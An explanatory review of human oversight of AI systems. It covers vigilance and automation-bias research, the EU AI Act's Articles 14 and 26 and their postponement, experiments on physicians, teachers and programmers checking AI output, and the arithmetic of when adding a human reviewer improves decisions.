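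They sum up their diagnosis as "oversight degrades the overseer", but much of their evidence concerns people using AI rather than overseeing it, such as early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also rely on developers' own accounts of how dull it is to supervise coding agents. The diagnosis is plausible and fits Bainbridge's argument, but they do not establish how much ability an overseer loses or how quickly.

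Their remedies include the measures above and several specific to agents. Developers would set limits on what an agent may do without approval, and let it finish a logical unit of work so that the user can review related changes together. Software would check whatever needs no judgement. A person would have to explicitly verify each consequential step before the agent took it, and in some designs would record their own view before seeing the agent's. Employers would remove output targets that discourage scrutiny, and bar people from approving work when they benefit from its approval.

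Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotation, planted errors, audits and separate reviewers keep working when an overseer's judgement weakens. This is a good reason to prefer those measures to another of their proposals, training people to recognise when their attention is flagging. Someone whose attention is flagging will struggle to notice it, and Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

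The proposals also include monitoring the overseers. If review times fall while approval rates stay the same, the reviewer may have stopped checking or may have become faster with practice. Planted errors would help to tell which. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to lose its value once people know it is a target. A reviewer who knows that the employer is timing each review can leave the page open for longer.

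One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as the plan unfolds. That difference could make adaptation harder, but it doesn't rule it out. The paper makes a stronger case against relying on better explanations, which many developers see as the solution. Users rarely read explanations closely, and an explanation can be wrong or increase misplaced trust. The paper doesn't test the package it proposes, so the case for applying it to agents rests mostly on older research into other machines.

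### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in areas such as education and asylum, as well as safety components of certain regulated products. Its main duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the official text, requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to carry out, or both.

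Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including to detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware that they may be prone to automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
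- intervene in its operation or stop it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar.

The powers to override and stop a system are useful only to someone who has noticed that something is wrong. Yet Article 14 contains nothing about fatigue, time on task or workload. It requires oversight to be effective but sets no test of effectiveness, such as a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider could supply a clear interface, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and the deployer could leave one person in front of the screen for eight hours. A court might decide that such oversight was not effective, but no specific requirement in the article rules out this arrangement.

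The rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is more concrete. Deployers may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 9% would get past both. The real figure would probably be higher, because a close lookalike is likely to fool both. The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

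Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. "Necessary support" could reasonably include breaks and a manageable workload, but the article mentions neither, and it lets deployers organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

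In Principle identifies an argument that deployers need not provide oversight at all, because the Act does not expressly tell them to. The commentary rejects this reading, since deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which must describe the oversight measures. That seems right, though it makes the deployer's duty depend on how well the provider wrote the instructions. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that in practice teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it satisfies Article 26.

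### Why awareness is hard to enforce

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They find little explanation of why legislators chose automation bias and no other. Their main complaint is that Article 14 requires only providers to enable awareness of the bias. Psychologists trace automation bias to many causes, including tiredness, workload, training, accountability and interface design. Providers control the interface and the instructions, but deployers control most of the rest. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read a matching duty for deployers into Article 26.

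They also doubt that making overseers aware of automation bias is enough. Providers may treat the requirement as a duty to notify, and add a paragraph about the bias to the manual. Many useful measures, such as a lighter workload, reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it. Providers might also encourage overseers to distrust the system, which could lead them to reject correct outputs and harm the deployer and whoever the decision concerns.

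Enforcement is difficult because awareness is a state of mind. An authority could instead look for automation bias itself, but a single bad decision rarely proves it, since an unbiased reviewer makes mistakes too. Re-enacting the process as an experiment would probably cost too much. Some decisions, as in the hiring example, have no agreed correct answer to compare with the reviewer's. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that courts will have to rely on expert testimony for now. Experts could, for instance, examine the time stamps on decisions for signs that the reviewer was not paying attention.

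Planted errors would solve part of this problem. They provide many data points with known answers during ordinary work, and an authority could use the results without proving what anyone was aware of. They would not help with contested judgements of fairness, and a poor catch rate might come from fatigue or lapses rather than automation bias. But if the legal standard is effective oversight, how many errors people miss matters more than why they miss them.

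EU data protection law considers how much a person actually influences a decision, which Article 14's awareness requirement does not cover. In a 2023 case about credit scoring, the Court of Justice held that a decision can count as automated when the outcome rests decisively on a machine's score, even if an employee formally has the power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that a company could comply with Articles 14 and 26 and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

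### The delayed start, and the missing guidance

These duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

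The amendment left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 alone but changed some of the rules around them. Organisations once had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems still need the competence required by Article 26. The Commission can also limit how Article 14 applies to certain products if other EU legislation already protects people at least as well.

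Guidance on what effective oversight involves is still at an early stage. The Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, as Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, but these deal with which systems count as high-risk. Under the drafts, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, a company cannot take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), separate guidelines will cover the requirements themselves. The Omnibus requires those guidelines to cover both Article 14 and Article 26, though such guidelines do not bind the courts.

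Technical standards may matter more, because a provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission requested standards in 2023, and in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council cited their delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standard on oversight to refer to the current state of research, so that providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up with what causes and reduces automation bias. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement empirically might be the "gold standard", but expect little support for imposing that cost on every high-risk system. Their cheaper alternative is a checklist of causes and remedies, verified by psychologists.

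## Where the two cases part, and the evidence from people who check AI

Critics and defenders of human oversight disagree about whether results from artificial tasks hold for people who monitor systems at work, why people miss an AI system's errors, and whether adding a reviewer improves the final decisions.

### Do laboratory findings carry over to real work?

Robert Mackie, a human factors researcher, objected in 1987 that signals are far more frequent in vigilance experiments than in real monitoring work. Grier (2003) says signals typically make up 2% to 5% of events in the laboratory, but acknowledges that the real rate may be lower. *Vigilance*, Judi See's 2014 review for Sandia National Laboratories in the US, notes that sentries, for example, often stand six-hour watches for weeks without detecting anything significant.

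This objection doesn't obviously help the defenders, because people miss a larger share of rare targets than of common ones. It could still weaken the case that performance declines over time. If observers become more reluctant to report signals because they learn in the first half-hour how rare signals are, a guard who has known this for years might perform poorly from the start of the watch and not get worse.

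In 1970, Loeb and Binford found a decrement in a listening task that contained only one signal per session. Molloy and Parasuraman also found a decrement in 1996, among students who faced a single failure in a simple task. A decrement therefore doesn't require frequent signals, though neither experiment tested people who had done the job for years.

In 1989, Thackray and Touchstone looked for complacency in a more realistic task and didn't find it. Their subjects monitored simulated air traffic for two hours, some with an automated aid that warned of possible collisions. The aid failed once early in the session and once late. People with the aid were somewhat slower to notice the first failure, but overall they monitored as well as people without it. Parasuraman's group replied in 1993 that these subjects had nothing else to do. That objection is convincing given the group's own results for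 people who only monitored.

Evidence from experienced operators is mixed. See describes a 1995 study at NORAD, the North American air-defence command, in which researchers added simulated aircraft to operators' live display. Detection did not fall with time on watch overall, only on the shift from midnight to seven in the morning. See calls this "entirely consistent" with laboratory research, but that overstates the match, since laboratory subjects show a decline without being up all night.

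In another study that See reviews, 42 working CCTV operators watched 90 minutes of footage from diamond-processing plants. About 23% lost concentration in the first half-hour, 60% in the second and 50% in the third. They drifted from the task and came back to it, which looks more like lapses than a steady decline. In a third study, 30 ships' officers spent eight days in a realistic bridge simulator. At the end of each four-hour watch, they had slower reactions and more lapses on a separate attention test. We can't infer from that test how many ships they would have missed.

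Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, interpret the occupational evidence more pessimistically. They cite a review, led by Sharpe, that found performance fell within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding work. Among lifeguards, experience affected the decline but did not eliminate it. They acknowledge research suggesting that experienced operators, such as those in nuclear plants, can partly compensate by using their knowledge of procedures and the current situation. Experience may help more when a monitor has a process to reason about than when the job is mostly scanning.

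More studies designed like the NORAD one would settle much of this. An employer would plant realistic failures in live work, about as rarely as real ones occur, and compare detection early and late in the shift. With one planted failure per shift, an employer would need about 160 shifts to detect a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 60% by the usual statistical standards. A large control room staffs that many shifts in a few weeks.

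Such studies would not settle whether checking an AI system's output one case at a time is a vigilance task. According to See, researchers have taken the features of a vigilance task from Mackworth's clock test: at least half an hour of continuous work, signals that are weak but clear to anyone alerted to them, signals that come rarely and without warning, and responses that have no effect on when signals appear. An engineer watching a display for faults works under all of these conditions. A caseworker who opens AI-drafted decisions one by one can pause between them, and might not recognise some of the errors even after a warning. Each decision also stays on the screen until the caseworker acts, which may remove much of the decrement, since Broadbent's oversized circles produced no decline when they stayed visible for more than two seconds. The extra time doesn't remove the effect of rarity,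 which Wolfe's observers showed even with unlimited time.

Sharpe and colleagues nevertheless class AI-assisted radiology and triage as passive oversight, which they consider the arrangement worst suited to human attention. That description fits someone who waits for an alarm better than a radiologist who reads every scan. Anyone with a log of reviewed cases and known errors could compare the share of errors caught early in a session with the share caught late. Two of the experiments below allow a crude version of this comparison, and neither shows a decline in people's ability to do the task.

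### Why do people miss an AI system's errors?

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers said that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, then made its advice worse in steps. It was correct on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. Half of the physicians saw the advice before answering. The others had to answer before seeing it and could then revise their answer, a technique called cognitive forcing.

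The physicians' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Time on task is an unlikely explanation, because half of them also answered before seeing the AI's advice, and those answers showed no significant decline. In the last three blocks, the physicians would have done better by ignoring the AI. Only six of the 48 reported unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked about changes, so the experiment mainly measured misplaced trust.

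Committing to an answer first did not help. Physicians who did so got 52% right in the last block, against 65% for those who saw the advice first, though with only 24 people in each group this gap could be chance. The result is discouraging for the proposal by Mitchell and colleagues that people record their own view before seeing an AI agent's. But the physicians' first answers did not become less accurate over time. Accuracy fell when they revised those answers, so an employer could keep the first answer and send any disagreement with the machine to someone else. The experiment is also weak evidence about rare failures, since the AI was wrong in half of the cases and always got worse in the same order.

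Experience gives only partial protection against this kind of trust. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

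These studies don't show whether people would have deferred as much to a human colleague. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one exercise with five answers already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 that was plainly incorrect. The fair grade was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers randomly attributed the proposal to a colleague or an algorithm, and each teacher then gave a grade.

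When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought the proposal came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they thought it came from an algorithm. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.3 points, or 22% of the average distance for those who thought it came from a colleague. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Each teacher judged only one exercise, with the errors in plain view, so the experiment measured deference rather than a decline in vigilance over time or a failure to find hidden errors.

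A teacher who left the harsh proposed grade unchanged would have been three points off. Teachers removed only about half of that error, whether they thought the grade came from an AI or a colleague, and most of the remaining error was there even when they thought it was a colleague's. Goulas and colleagues attribute the extra deference to AI mainly to the algorithm's perceived competence. That explanation is shaky because teachers rated algorithms as less able than human graders in both situations, and the researchers collected those ratings only after the grading.

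People can also give AI too little weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which participants responded too little to the AI's predictions, largely because they overestimated the accuracy of their own judgement. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, so someone can undervalue a machine's advice and still check less carefully because of it.

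By contrast, programmers who supervised a coding agent often failed to fix defects in code that passed the supplied checks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the checks in two, and passed them but contained a defect in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects that passed the checks and had usable results.

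Participants did something beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases, but often what they did could not have exposed the defect, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own work. One program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the mistake, because the balance should have been zero. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence of the defect. In five, they had the evidence but misread it, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures.

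So most of these misses involved errors that participants could not see from the checks they chose to run. Misplaced trust may have led them to stop looking too soon, but the results show no sign of a vigilance decrement. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions performed. Skill probably mattered too, since advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

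Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the finding is fragile. If it holds, planting an error to keep reviewers alert may sharpen their attention for the next case but do little for the ones after it.

To separate the causes, researchers would need to plant obvious and subtle errors early and late in a long session, and attribute some of the work to AI and some to people. They would then return the cases each reviewer had wrongly passed and say that every one contained a mistake. If reviewers had missed obvious errors mainly late in the session, breaks should help. If they had missed more errors in work attributed to AI from the start, the problem is too much trust in AI. Finding the errors that reviewers still missed after the warning would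 take better tests or more expertise, not more rest.

### Does adding a reviewer improve the result?

Even a reviewer who catches many errors can make the results worse by overturning correct decisions. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions, 1% of them wrong, and its reviewer catches 80% of the errors. A better machine gets only 0.1% wrong, but its reviewer sees so few errors that they catch only 40% of them. Both reviewers also overturn 1% of the correct decisions.

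| | Machine wrong in 1% of cases | Machine wrong in 0.1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors | 100 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 80 | 4 |
| Errors that get through | 20 | 6 |
| Correct decisions the reviewer overturns | 99 | about 100 |
| Wrong decisions without a reviewer | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong decisions with a reviewer | 119 | about 106 |

If both kinds of mistake cost the same, each reviewer does more harm than good, and the one who checks the better machine does far more. Often they don't cost the same. Let *p* be the machine's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. Leaving aside the reviewer's wages, adding a reviewer pays when

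*p* × *h* × (cost of a missed error) > (1 − *p*) × *f* × (cost of a wrongly overturned decision).

With the first machine, a missed error has to do at least 1.24 times as much harm as a wrongly overturned decision. With the better machine, it has to do about 25 times as much. A hospital that uses software to match blood for transfusion would easily meet that condition, since a mismatch can kill and an unnecessary second test causes a delay. An employer that ranks job applicants probably would not, because either mistake may leave a suitable person without an interview.

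The same arithmetic shows when a stricter criterion is better. Suppose the better machine's reviewer demands more evidence before overturning a decision, and the catch rate falls from 40% to 30% while wrongful overturns fall from 1% to 0.2%. The reviewer now catches three errors and wrongly overturns about 20 correct decisions, so the review is worthwhile if a missed error does at least about seven times as much harm as a wrongly overturned decision. The change would leave the hospital worse off, but it would benefit an organisation for which a missed error does ten times as much harm.

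In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but slightly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than people alone when people were better at the task than the machine, and worse than the machine alone when the machine was better. This is a problem for human oversight because organisations have most reason to automate the tasks that machines do better. However, the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they tested older systems than the ones people now oversee. Schlicker's physicians fit the pattern. In the first block, when the AI was right 90% of the time, they reached 81% with its help.

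Combining human and AI judgments can only beat both if the two make different mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using 3,957 questions on matters such as facts, bias and unsafe actions by AI agents. The AI was right on 65.3% of the questions, and the most common answer among three human raters was right on 62.5%. Only the raters' answer was right on 12.7% of the questions, and only the AI's was right on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which answer to believe would have scored 78.0%.

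Nobody knows in advance which answer to trust. Shi and colleagues tried 260 rules for choosing between the two, based on measures such as stated confidence. Even with the best rule in each case, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better source alone. They also showed raters three candidate answers from the AI, with short reasons. On questions the AI got wrong, raters who saw these were 20.6% accurate, against 36.7% for raters without help. On questions the AI got right, accuracy was higher with help, so overall accuracy hardly changed, but raters corrected fewer of the AI's errors. This comparison was observational, so the help may not account for the whole difference. The researchers also chose questions on which AI systems often fail, so the study is a poor guide to rare errors.

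People seem to add most when they know something that the machine doesn't. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, while contextual information about the patient did. AI assistance also doesn't always improve on what people do without it. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, had teams assess whether social science research could be reproduced. A stronger human role helped, since AI-assisted teams did better than AI-led ones, but they did not outperform teams working without AI.

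To find out whether its reviewers help, an organisation could randomly assign some cases to the machine alone and others to the machine plus a reviewer. Independent experts would then audit a sample from each group, without knowing which group each case came from, and count both missed errors and wrongly overturned decisions. If errors are rare, the trial would need many cases. The organisation would also need a safe way to let the unreviewed decisions take effect, or would have to run the trial on past cases. Logging the errors that reviewers catch takes much less work, but in the invented example the log would show 80 successes for one reviewer and four for the other, and would omit the roughly 100 correct decisions that each of them wrongly overturned.
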